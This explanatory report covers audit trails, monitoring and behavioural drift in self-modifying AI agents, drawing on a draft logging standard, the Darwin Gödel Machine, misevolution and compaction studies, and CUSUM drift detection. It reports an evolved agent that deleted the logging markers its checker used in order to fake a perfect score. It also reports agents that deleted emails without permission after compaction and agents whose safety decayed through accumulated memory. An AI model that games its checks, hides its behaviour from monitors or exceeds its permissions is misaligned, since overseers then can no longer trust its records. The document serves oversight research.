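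Sharif's draft is not a standard, and its "standards track" label shows only what Sharif intends it to become. The IETF's page for the first version, from March 2026, lists it as an individual submission with no publication stream and no responsible area director. A second version followed on 19 August 2026 and expires in February 2027. This section still covers the draft because it is unusually specific about who writes the log and when.

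Each record is a JSON object, a common format for structured text, with twelve mandatory fields, including the record, agent and session identifiers, the agent's version, the time, the action's type and outcome, and the hash of the previous record. A record may also carry a signature or a timestamp from an outside authority. A session begins with an entry that should list the agent's tools and contain a hash of its configuration. It should end with an entry that contains a session hash, computed from the hashes of the earlier records. Sharif recommends storing this hash in a separate system that only accepts additions, which provides the outside copy that a chain needs.

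Unlike in the chain above, each record stores its predecessor's hash but not its own, so the chain does not yet cover the newest record. The session hash does not cover the closing entry either. A signature can fill both gaps, but signatures are optional.

The second version of the draft mainly adds requirements about when log entries are written, because an entry written after an action can show that the action took place, but not that anyone checked it first. A new field states whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. If a policy check blocks an action or passes it to a human, the agent's log must contain the decision before anything else happens. For high-risk systems, an entry must also precede every action that changes something outside the agent, and a second entry must record the result.

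In Sharif's worked example, an agent sends a payment of £500 in a session with six entries: the start, a request for sanctions screening, the response, the approval, the payment and the close. The approval is timestamped ten milliseconds before the payment. But a program can write entries late and backdate them. The draft forbids this, but an auditor needs outside evidence to detect it, such as a timestamp from an independent authority and the bank's own time for the payment.

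The second version also distinguishes self-recording from independent recording. An agent with no cryptographic identity, or only a self-issued one, may write its own log but should declare that it does. For agents with a stronger identity, the draft recommends a separate component that signs entries with its own key. This could be a gateway that records the agent's requests before forwarding them.

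Sharif argues that such a component has no incentive to omit or alter records. This seems too optimistic if the same company runs the agent and the gateway. A stronger suggestion, in the draft's appendix, is to keep two copies of the log, one for daily use and one that only accepts additions. Someone other than the agent's operator, such as an outside auditor, would hold the second copy. Comparing the copies every hour or day would expose changes to either.

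A gateway also misses anything that doesn't pass through it. It records a payment or a call to an outside service, but an agent may add a line to its own memory file without sending a request through the gateway. For self-modifying systems, the recorder also has to sit between the agent and its own files.

The draft has other limitations for self-modifying systems. It has an event type for configuration changes but no field for a diff, and to protect privacy it allows the log to hold only hashes of inputs and outputs. A hash can confirm that a text presented later is the original, but nobody can recover the text from the hash. The diff, the model's reasoning and the full requests would therefore have to go into a second store, and if that store fails, the chain proves only that something existed. The draft also does not allow a session to branch, so a system that builds a tree of versions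 needs a separate session for each branch.

Deletion is the hardest part to reconcile with integrity. European privacy law sometimes obliges a company to erase personal data, so the draft lets the company replace an entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the entry's place in the chain. The tombstone doesn't match the hash in the next entry, so it also carries the original entry's hash, and a verifier accepts the mismatch. But someone who controls the log could use a tombstone to remove an embarrassing entry and give privacy as the reason. An auditor would see that an entry was missing, and perhaps what type it was, but would need another source to learn its contents.

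Processing time and storage are not much of an obstacle. By the draft's estimates, hashing and signing take about two milliseconds per record, and an agent that writes 10,000 records a day needs 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes of storage a year.

### Looking for missing entries

An unbroken chain shows that nobody removed an entry from the middle, but not that the recorder logged everything. To test completeness, an auditor needs to compare the log with something outside it.

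The comparison is easy for changes to an agent's own files. The latest change record contains the hash of the new version, so the harness can hash the file in use and compare the two. If they differ, something has changed the file without a record. If the harness does this only once a day, an agent could alter its instructions, work under the altered version and restore the original before the next check. The check should therefore run at the start of every session, and again whenever the agent reloads a file.

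When an agent acts in the outside world, an auditor can check its log against the other party's records. Suppose the shop's bank lists 500 refunds in a month and 20 of them are missing from the agent's log. An auditor who picks 50 refunds at random from the bank's list and looks for each in the log has about an 88% chance of finding at least one gap. The sample has to come from the bank's list, since a sample from the log would contain only refunds that the agent had recorded.

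If only one refund is missing, the same sample finds it just 10% of the time. This matters for incentives. Let R be what an incident costs a company if it appears in the log, let C be what it costs if the company hides it and an auditor finds out, and let q be the chance of that. A company that cares only about money will hide the incident if

q × C < R

With q at 10%, the penalty for hiding an incident has to be more than ten times the loss from admitting it. Harsher consequences for recorded incidents give companies more reason to hide them unless C or q rises as well. This very simple model leaves out employees who talk and managers who are honest, but it suggests that a regulator who wants full records should penalise logged incidents less than concealed ones.

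### The Darwin Gödel Machine

If versions of an AI system that log less get better scores, the system can come to leave gaps in its records without having anything like a fear of penalties. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs, which they consider impossible in practice, with test scores. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a model with fixed weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats a loop:

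1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The resulting child attempts a set of coding tasks, starting with ten simple checks of whether it can still edit code.
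4. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. If not, the system discards it.

The agents can't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The weights stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the agent's code, such as better editing tools. Two control versions did worse. One always used the original agent to write the modifications, and the other always built on the latest agent and kept no archive.

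The archive is a good record of lineage. It holds the code of each surviving agent, so anyone can compare an agent with its parent and see what the parent changed. But it is an incomplete audit trail, because the loop discards the children that fail, along with any record of how many attempts a parent needed.

The researchers also gave the system a different goal, to reduce tool-use hallucination. A model hallucinates tool use when it writes as if it had called a tool that it never called, for example by making up the output of a successful test run. The false output then becomes part of the model's context, and the model may later rely on tests that never ran. The researchers measured these hallucinations with a checker that relied on special markers in the agent's tool-use log.

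Some versions made legitimate progress on reducing hallucinations. Another reached a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. It still hallucinated, but the checker could not detect this without the markers.

Because the archive kept the agent's code and ancestry, the researchers could trace the perfect score to the edit that removed the logging. But someone had to look at the code behind the suspiciously good result, and the archive did not prevent the edit. The loop admits any agent that works and favours high scorers as parents, so an agent that raises its score by evading its checker is more likely to have descendants.

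The case also shows that each record has to be independent of the agents. The agents could not reach the archive, but their own code wrote the log of tool use, and the score depended on that log. If a harness outside the agents' code had recorded each tool call as it happened, removing the markers would have achieved nothing. Treating a missing log as a failed test, not a clean one, would also be sensible.

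The model need not have intended to deceive anyone. A loop that generates variants and keeps the highest-scoring ones will tend to find whatever raises the score, including gaps in the record. This is a good reason to keep the recorder and the checker out of reach of any self-modifying system, however well it has behaved so far.

### The tools behind the record

Even a reader who has the complete source code of every version relies on other software to turn it into a running program. Ken Thompson described this problem in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler is the program that translates source code into the binary code a computer executes. Thompson imagined a compiler that adds a hidden way in whenever it translates the program that checks users' passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would find this trick, so he added a second one, which inserts both tricks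 into the new compiler whenever the compiler translates its own source code. The programmer can then delete both tricks from the source, and each new version of the compiler built with the old one will still contain them.

An audit trail of diffs has the same weakness, since it records the source code. If an agent can change the program that applies its edits, or the one that displays them to a reviewer, the diffs may look harmless while the running system does something else. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, therefore argues for treating the systems that record and display an AI's behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. He adds that current models still seem fairly bad at concealing misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning.

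David A. Wheeler replied to Thompson in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). Suppose an auditor has a compiler's source code and a suspect binary supposedly built from it. The auditor first compiles the source with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting compiler will differ from the suspect binary, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should behave the same way. The auditor then uses it to compile the same source again. If the suspect binary has not been tampered with, this second result should match it bit for bit, because both came from the same source through compilers that behave alike. Any difference between the second result and the suspect binary needs to be explained.

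The method works only if the second compiler does not contain the same trick and compilation gives the same result every time. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so somebody still has to read the source.

The approach carries over well to the parts of an AI system that consist of text and code. If the log records every change as an event, as in ActiveGraph, a second program written by different programmers can use the log to rebuild the current instructions, memory and harness. An auditor can then compare the result with the running system. The approach is much less useful for weights, because rounding alone may make a repeated training run differ from the first.

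### What outside reviewers get to see

Most readers of an AI company's records see only what the company selects. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) faced this limit when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. They based the review solely on Anthropic's internal Risk Report of August 2026, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues state that its comments led only to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions. They expect different terms for future reviews.

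A review on such terms can find weak arguments and contradictions in a company's report, but not incidents that the report omits. To test whether a company's records understate the risk, reviewers would have to draw their own random sample of the underlying sessions and apply the company's definition of an incident. If the company reports 3 incidents per 10,000 sessions and the reviewers find 12 in a sample of that size, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the reported rate were correct, the probability of finding 12 or more would be less than one in 10,000. A sample of 500 sessions would be too small, because the reported rate implies an average of only 0.15 incidents, and reviewers would probably find none even if the true rate were several times higher.

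Some reviewers are now getting more direct access to the systems and data they assess. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will put six people inside the company for four months. One of the claims it will assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which is partly a claim about how complete OpenAI's records are. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

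The terms for publication are more precise than those of the earlier METR review. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

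## Behavioural drift: what it means and where it has been measured

Even a complete and accurate log does not settle whether an agent now treats people differently. Settling that requires defining what counts as a change in behaviour.

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in the distribution of an agent's actions on a fixed distribution of tasks. Let D be a fixed mix of tasks. Let π₀(a | x) be the probability that the baseline version takes action a on task x, and let π₁(a | x) be the same probability for a later version. A common measure of how far apart they are is the total variation distance, averaged over the tasks:

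d = average over x in D of ½ Σₐ |π₁(a | x) − π₀(a | x)|

The distance d is 0 if the two versions behave alike on every task and 1 if they never take the same action. Suppose the shop's agent used to refund 10% of damaged items immediately and ask for a photo of the rest, but now refunds 25% immediately. On those tasks, d is 0.15.

The change counts as lasting only if it reappears when the test is repeated in new sessions. Drift can happen suddenly or gradually. Measuring it also requires deciding what counts as an action. If every difference in wording counted, nearly any edit would cause drift, so it makes sense to group responses by their consequences, such as a refund, a photo request or a refusal.

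### Other explanations for a change in behaviour

Data drift is a change in the mix of tasks that reach the system. Suppose a bad batch of lamps raises the share of customers who report damage from 10% to 30%, and the agent still refunds half of them. Refunds rise from 5% to 15% of all conversations, although the agent treats each kind of customer as before. Holding D fixed avoids mistaking this rise for behavioural drift.

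Concept drift is a change in the right answer to the same task. If the shop lowers its limit for automatic refunds from $40 to $25 and nobody tells the agent, the agent will keep refunding $30 items, which is now wrong even though its behaviour has not drifted.

Random variation can look like drift in small samples. An agent with a 20% chance of offering a refund in each conversation will make between 5 and 15 offers in about 95% of samples of 50 conversations, so a rise from 7 to 13 is weak evidence of drift. *PRECEPT* (2026) describes a method for teaching coding agents to write more secure code. The method updates the agent from batches of tasks because one task is too few to distinguish the effect of a change from the variation between runs.

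If a provider silently replaces the model, the distribution of the system's behaviour on fixed tasks can shift permanently. This shift counts as behavioural drift under the definition, but the system did not cause it, and its change records will not explain it. One check is to run an archived copy of the agent, with its old instructions, memory and tools, using the same model name. If the copy's behaviour no longer matches its recorded baseline, something outside those components has probably changed.

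### Why distance from a baseline does not show harm

Suppose a fault in the shop's date calculation makes its agent reject valid returns, which make up 30% of all requests. The agent repairs its own tool and now accepts them. Its action has changed completely on 30% of tasks, so d = 0.30. This change is large, but it is an improvement.

Now suppose that one customer in 5,000 asks for another customer's home address. The baseline version always refuses, and a later version always complies. If nothing else has changed, d = 0.0002, 1,500 times smaller than the distance for the repair. An alarm set at 0.05 would go off for the repair but not for the leak. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would probably not reveal the leak either, since it has about an 82% chance of containing no such request.

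The probe set should contain more of the rare, dangerous requests, but choosing them requires a view about what the agent ought to do. The distance also doesn't show whether a change is an improvement. An agent that starts giving out addresses and one that stops have moved equally far from their baselines. The Agent Stability Index combines several measurements into one score, but this does not remove the problem if the measurements only compare the agent with its earlier self.

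A second standard is therefore needed to state what the system should do, regardless of what its earlier versions did. An opinion piece in Mint by a technology consultant and venture capitalist proposes a version of this, in which companies would regularly grade an agent on a held-back set of its original tasks and keep a charter, a statement of its mandate, outside the agent's memory. The charter would take precedence if the two conflicted. For regulated products, the law also sets tests for which changes are allowed.

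The standard has to cover usefulness as well as safety, because an agent that refuses every request will never leak an address. *PRECEPT* notes that code rejecting every input likewise passes security tests, so its method counts a success only if the code both works and is secure.

The baseline is still useful because no charter can cover everything. A shop might not think to write down that refunds should not double. If they do, a large distance from the baseline gives somebody a reason to look, though it can't show whether the change is good or bad.

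### The misevolution experiments

Shao and colleagues use the term misevolution for self-modification that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. Their experiments cover changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow, and most compare the agent's safety before and after the change.

To follow changes in the weights, Shao and colleagues ran Absolute-Zero, which trains a model on coding tasks it invents itself, for 200 steps on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and its Coder counterpart. Every ten steps they tested the model on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and used a classifier to judge which responses were safe. The share of safe responses declined gradually. The published curves are smoothed, so they show the trend better than the effect of any particular ten steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Base lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so the result may not carry over directly to finished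 assistants. A short round of safety training afterwards raised an evolved model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

To test the effect of memory, the researchers had SE-Agent, a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B-Instruct, work on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and distil strategies from its attempts. They then gave it requests for malicious code, with and without those strategies in its context.

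| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Attack success rate | 0.6% | 20.6% |

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that achieve their aim. With memory, the refusal and attack success rates add up to 75%, so in a quarter of cases the agent neither refused nor did what the request aimed for. The weights stayed the same throughout. Telling the model that its memories were only for reference partly restored the refusal rate, to 66.9%.

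Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of conversation between users and a service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and gave the agent ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. With only ten queries, one answer changes the measured safety rate by ten percentage points, so the exact timing is uncertain. Even so, a monitor that looks only for slow trends could miss sudden drift like this.

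In a related test, the researchers wrote histories by hand for 40 cases. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, repeated the rewarded behaviour against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, no model did so. This shows how strongly such a memory can influence an agent, but not how often agents acquire one in ordinary use.

Changing only the workflow also had a large effect. An optimiser called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving how an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved programming tasks. The agent's refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow generated three answers and selected one. The selection step favoured detailed answers, which tend to be more dangerous when the request is malicious, although the workflow itself looked harmless.

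In the tool experiments, agents that created a tool in one task and reused it in a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average across eight models. There was no earlier version to compare them with, so this is evidence of a hazard in self-modification, but not of drift.

### Tests by other teams and on newer models

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the SE-Agent experiment did not rule out that a longer prompt alone weakens refusals. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for prompt length in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents first built up experience from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, then received harmful instructions. In a control condition, the researchers replaced the retrieved experience with extra system instructions of the same length.

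The attack success rates on BrowserART, a set of harmful tasks for web agents, were as follows.

| Model | Before | With experience | With other text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Claude's rise is small enough that chance might explain it, but every model showed a rise, and the added length had little effect. When the agents kept learning during the test, their attack success rates rose early and never returned to the starting level.

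Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the content of the experience, because a record of completed tasks contains many examples of how to proceed and few of when to stop. They read the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and most fitted this explanation. In some, however, the experience had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it finish a task that a formatting fault had blocked. This was the main cause in 38.9% of Claude's cases in the household test. In such cases the agent had apparently become more able rather than less cautious, but an attack success rate doesn't show which change occurred.

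Adding experience of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests. The type of component seems to matter too. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) studied isolated groups of agents and found that reinforcement learning steadily lowered their safety. Shared memory weakened their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) more slowly but reduced their truthfulness more sharply.

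*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested MiniMax-M2.7, a 2026 model, in four agents, including Claude Code and Hermes. Combining these agents with several methods for turning past work into skills gave 21 setups. Each setup went through 25 task sequences that alternated between malicious and harmless work. Each sequence ended with three harmless tasks in a new session, with only the skill library carried over. All 21 setups wrote unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session.

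Their results also support having a second standard. Learning raised performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations and the success of malicious tasks in 17. A company that tracked only performance would often have seen an improvement.

An attacker supplied some of the experience here, so this is not a plain replication. Zhao and colleagues used harmless experience but did not test any models from 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has since included the memory and tool tests in a broader risk assessment. It is still uncertain how much the strongest current models drift after harmless work alone.

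### Memories that change tool settings

Work on other kinds of memory effect does include 2026 models. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that 608 of 6,062 tools have settings that an agent's memories could wrongly influence, a finding repeated in the Mint article. In one example, an agent remembers that a user likes to skim novels. When the user asks it to merge a large product catalogue, the agent sets the validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

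The researchers built 105 scenarios of this kind in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Each agent attempted the task with no memories, with neutral ones and with memories of an irrelevant personal preference. For each condition they calculated the share of critical settings that moved from their no-memory value to a worse one. The drift is then

Δ = r_b − r_n

where r_b is this share with the biased memories and r_n is the share with the neutral ones. The neutral memories control for the mere presence of extra text, which Tallam's experiment did not.

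All eight models drifted, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The biased share ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 and the neutral share from 0.05 to 0.12. These figures describe a worst case, because the researchers revised each scenario up to four times to maximise drift in GPT-5.2. The researchers also gave agents biased memories from other scenarios, which shared no key words with the task. Gemini still showed 85% of its earlier drift and GPT-5.4 showed 41%, so matching vocabulary contributed to the drift but was not essential.

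Dabas and colleagues identified the 608 tools by having a language model read tool descriptions and flag settings that looked susceptible, not by observing drift in real use. They then put 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools through their stress test, and 42 of the flagged tools drifted, compared with 3 of the others. If these rates hold for the whole collection, about 510 flagged tools and 330 unflagged ones would drift under the same pressure, or roughly 14% of the total. The estimate for unflagged tools is very rough because it rests on three cases. Dabas and colleagues leave open how often such memories arise and cause trouble in practice.

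In one test on a real tool description, the agent made a private code project public even though health-privacy rules applied to the code. A reviewer of the memory log would have found only a remark about the user's relaxed attitude to risk. Instructing GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its biased share from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the neutral 0.07.

### Rules lost in a summary

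A model's context window limits how much text it can read at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the harness usually has a model summarise the history and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, can remove a rule that the agent had been following.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested nine rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. Each session stated the rule, continued with ordinary work and ended with a request that would break it. None of the seven models broke a rule when they could see the full history. After the history was compacted, they broke one in 30% of episodes.

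Mint correctly gives the size of this study as 1,323 episodes, but that number may mislead. Chen divided the episodes among seven conditions, including deliberate attacks and a defence, so the 30% figure comes from only 189 of them. When no rule forbade the action, the models took it 47% of the time, so compaction brought back roughly two thirds of the behaviour that the rule had suppressed.

Results also varied widely around the average. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of episodes, Gemini-3.5-flash in 4% and GLM-5.1 in none. GLM-5.1 did well because of its summaries. When it continued from a summary written by DeepSeek, it violated rules for which models have no strong prior habit 53% of the time. When a summary left out the rule, GLM-5.1 broke it 60% of the time, and putting the rule back reduced violations to zero. Compliance with company-specific rules fell far more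 than compliance with general safety norms, which models tend to follow without a reminder. Chen asked for very short summaries, and longer ones kept more of the rules.

A second team found a similar effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. Repeating that instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions to 13.

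Results are more mixed with stronger models and realistic tasks. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly depended on how early compaction began. Yet in a programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth about two. Claude's summaries omitted 0.51 rules on average and GPT-5.3-Codex's omitted 2.73. In real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build but 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a lost goal from the files it has produced, but it may have no record of a prohibition outside the conversation.

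These omissions did not explain the cheating that Salle and colleagues observed, because it began before the first compaction. An agent already breaking a rule may also have little reason to repeat that rule in a summary, so the cheating could cause the omission.

Compaction is a borderline case of behavioural drift because it changes only the temporary working context. A new session that reloads the original rules should behave as before. But when a session runs for weeks, the difference between a temporary change and a lasting one matters little to the people affected. The change is no longer temporary if the agent saves the summary to memory and reads it in later sessions.

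When memory systems merge or rewrite stored notes, they can also keep a claim but drop the source's restrictions on its use, so the new note appears to have more authority than it should. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored note with its authority eliminated the unauthorised actions that had followed these rewrites.

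## How drift is measured over time

Most of the experiments so far tested an agent once before a change and once after it. A company that runs a self-modifying agent for months has a long series of versions, each slightly different from the last, and must decide after every update whether the differences amount to drift.

Suppose the online shop runs a probe set of 200 tasks on each new version of its agent and counts violations, which are conversations where the agent breaks one of the shop's written rules. The original version breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, so a run typically produces 4 violations. Each update raises the rate by 0.2 percentage points, so it reaches 4% after ten updates and 12% after fifty.

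### What to measure, and on which tasks

A violation rate has a direction, since more violations are worse, but it covers only the rules that the shop has written down. *RADE* (2026) proposes a broader measure for two successive versions, t and t+1:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the kind of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. D is the share of requests for which the two versions choose different kinds of outcome. A reviewer can examine those requests whether or not a rule covers them. D does not detect changes within one kind of outcome. If the shop's agent still answers questions about returns but now gives the wrong deadline, D stays at zero. Chance also contributes to D. If an agent declines each request with a probability of 2% and otherwise answers, two runs of the same version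 will disagree on about 4% of requests.

An average over all tasks can hide drift that affects only one kind of task. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a loss of quality limited to a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never raised an alarm, even when a strong model checked 30% of the items. A monitor that tested each topic separately did raise one with the same share of items checked. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends sorting probe tasks into risk categories, giving each category its own threshold and running every task several times. Each category must have enough tasks to reveal a change. If the shop splits its 200 tasks into ten categories, each will have 20 tasks and an average of 0.4 violations, which is too few to reveal a doubling of the violation rate.

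*RADE* also calls for a fixed set of probe tasks to compare versions of the agent, and a fresh set from a changed mix of requests to show how it handles things customers have only recently begun to ask. A self-modifying agent may store the fixed tasks in its memory and learn from them, so the shop should run the tests on a copy of the agent and delete the copy afterwards. Neither set is likely to reveal very rare failures.

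### Comparing each version with the one before

In the shop's case, comparing each new version with its predecessor at a gate reveals almost nothing. The expected difference between two batches is 200 × 0.002 = 0.4 violations. The count in one batch varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 2.0. The standard deviation of the difference between two batches is √2 times as large, or about 2.8, which is seven times the expected difference. The shop would need about 80,000 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.2% with an ordinary test at the 5% level.

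The noise is smaller if the same few tasks fail almost every time, because those failures appear in both batches and cancel out. This is another reason to keep a fixed set of tasks. But a gate that rejects only updates significantly worse than the last version would still accept more than nine in ten updates like the shop's, and each decision would look reasonable on its own.

### Frozen and rolling baselines

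A frozen baseline stays at one version, usually the last one that people examined thoroughly. The shop's agent averages 0.4 more violations per batch with each update, so after twenty updates the shop compares an average of 12 violations with the baseline's 4. Since every later comparison relies on the baseline, the shop should measure it with far more than one batch. A single batch from the original version has about an 11% chance of containing 7 or more violations, and against that baseline the agent would look normal even at a violation rate of 3.5%.

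A rolling baseline moves with the system, so it hides slow drift. If the shop compares each version with the average of the previous five, that average is centred three updates back, and the expected gap is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 violations. The gap is still 1.2 after fifty updates, when the agent breaks a rule in 12% of tasks. In general, if the rate rises by δ per update and the baseline covers the last w versions, the gap settles at δ(w + 1)/2 however far the system has moved.

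People use rolling baselines because a system that learns will move away from a fixed baseline for legitimate reasons. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated a group of agents that answered questions from memory and learned from one another, while the right answers to some questions changed over time. Their monitor raised an alarm when a summary of the group's behaviour fell outside limits computed from a reference period. Limits from an early period caused repeated false alarms as the agents learned. Limits that followed recent behaviour avoided these false alarms but failed to detect an agent that gradually turned harmful, and the other agents' accuracy settled at a lower level. The same monitor easily detected a sudden change.

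Helm and colleagues conjecture that this trade-off applies to every monitor. It seems unavoidable for a monitor that only compares behaviour with earlier behaviour. Counting rule violations partly avoids it, because an agent that learns a new product's price changes its answers without breaking a rule. A shop can also use both kinds of baseline, a rolling one to detect sudden changes and a frozen one to detect accumulated change. It can let only a named person replace the frozen baseline and record each replacement in the audit trail.

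A baseline sometimes has to be replaced, such as when a provider releases a new model. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending the agent, discarding the old baseline and building a new one before the agent returns to work. This avoids comparisons with a model that no longer exists, but it could also build past drift into the new baseline. If the shop's agent has reached a 4% violation rate by then, a baseline built from its current behaviour would treat 4% as normal. Before accepting the new baseline, the shop should check it against the old violation rate and its own rules.

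### Choosing a distance

Companies that monitor language models mostly use two general-purpose measures, according to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026). For continuous quantities such as the length of a reply, they use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For categories, they use the Population Stability Index,

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of category i in the baseline and qᵢ is its share now. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable. When the shop's violation rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the index is only 0.014, and the rate would have to more than quadruple to reach 0.1. The index responds mainly to changes in common outcomes, so for a rare and harmful one it is better to count the outcome directly.

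### The cumulative sum test

The shop can reduce noise by pooling batches. In four batches, or 800 tasks, it would expect 16 violations at a 2% rate and 32 at a 4% rate, with noise of about 4. But the larger window responds more slowly to change. If the rate suddenly doubles from 2% to 4%, the expected count rises from 16 to only 20 after the first new batch.

The cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids having to choose a window in advance. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) places the monitoring of language models in this tradition, where the aim is to detect a change soon after it happens without too many false alarms. The shop keeps a running score that starts at zero. If xₜ is the number of violations in batch t, then

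Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

and the shop raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. The allowance k is the number of violations at which a batch favours neither of two hypotheses. For a normal rate of 2% and an unacceptable rate of 4%, a violation is twice as likely under the second hypothesis, and a task without one is slightly less likely (0.96 against 0.98). The two effects balance at

k = 200 × ln(0.98 / 0.96) / ln((0.04 × 0.98) / (0.02 × 0.96)) ≈ 5.8

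A batch with more than 5.8 violations raises the score S, and one with fewer lowers it. At a 2% violation rate, S falls by an average of 1.8 per batch and keeps returning to zero. At a steady 4%, it rises by an average of 8 − 5.8 = 2.2 per batch. Starting from zero, its expected value reaches 8.8 on the fourth batch, which crosses a threshold of 8.

For the shop's gradual drift, the table gives the path that S would follow if every batch contained exactly the expected number of violations.

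| Update | Violation rate | Expected violations | Change in S | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8% | 5.6 | none, as S cannot go below 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 6.0 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 3.2% | 6.4 | +0.6 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 3.4% | 6.8 | +1.0 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.6% | 7.2 | +1.4 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 3.8% | 7.6 | +1.8 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 4.0% | 8.0 | +2.2 | 7.2 |
| 11 | 4.2% | 8.4 | +2.6 | 9.8 |

The alarm comes at the eleventh update, even though no version differs from its predecessor by more than 0.4 expected violations. The test works because k is a fixed baseline. If the shop recalculated k from recent batches, the slow change would again go undetected.

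The choice of k also makes small increases hard to detect. If the agent's rate rises to 2.8% and stays there, it breaks rules 40% more often than at the start, but the average batch still lowers the score, so an alarm could take a very long time. To distinguish 2% from 3%, the shop would need a k of about 4.9, plus either a higher threshold or more tasks to keep false alarms rare.

### False alarms and delay

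Two averages describe how well such a monitor works. The average run length is the expected number of batches until a false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the expected number of batches between a real change and the alarm. Raising the threshold increases both, but it increases the average run length much more. With a threshold of 8, the shop can expect a false alarm at most once in about 300 batches. With a threshold of 12, it can expect one at most once in about 5,200 batches, while the alarm for a steady 4% rate comes at the sixth batch instead of the fourth.

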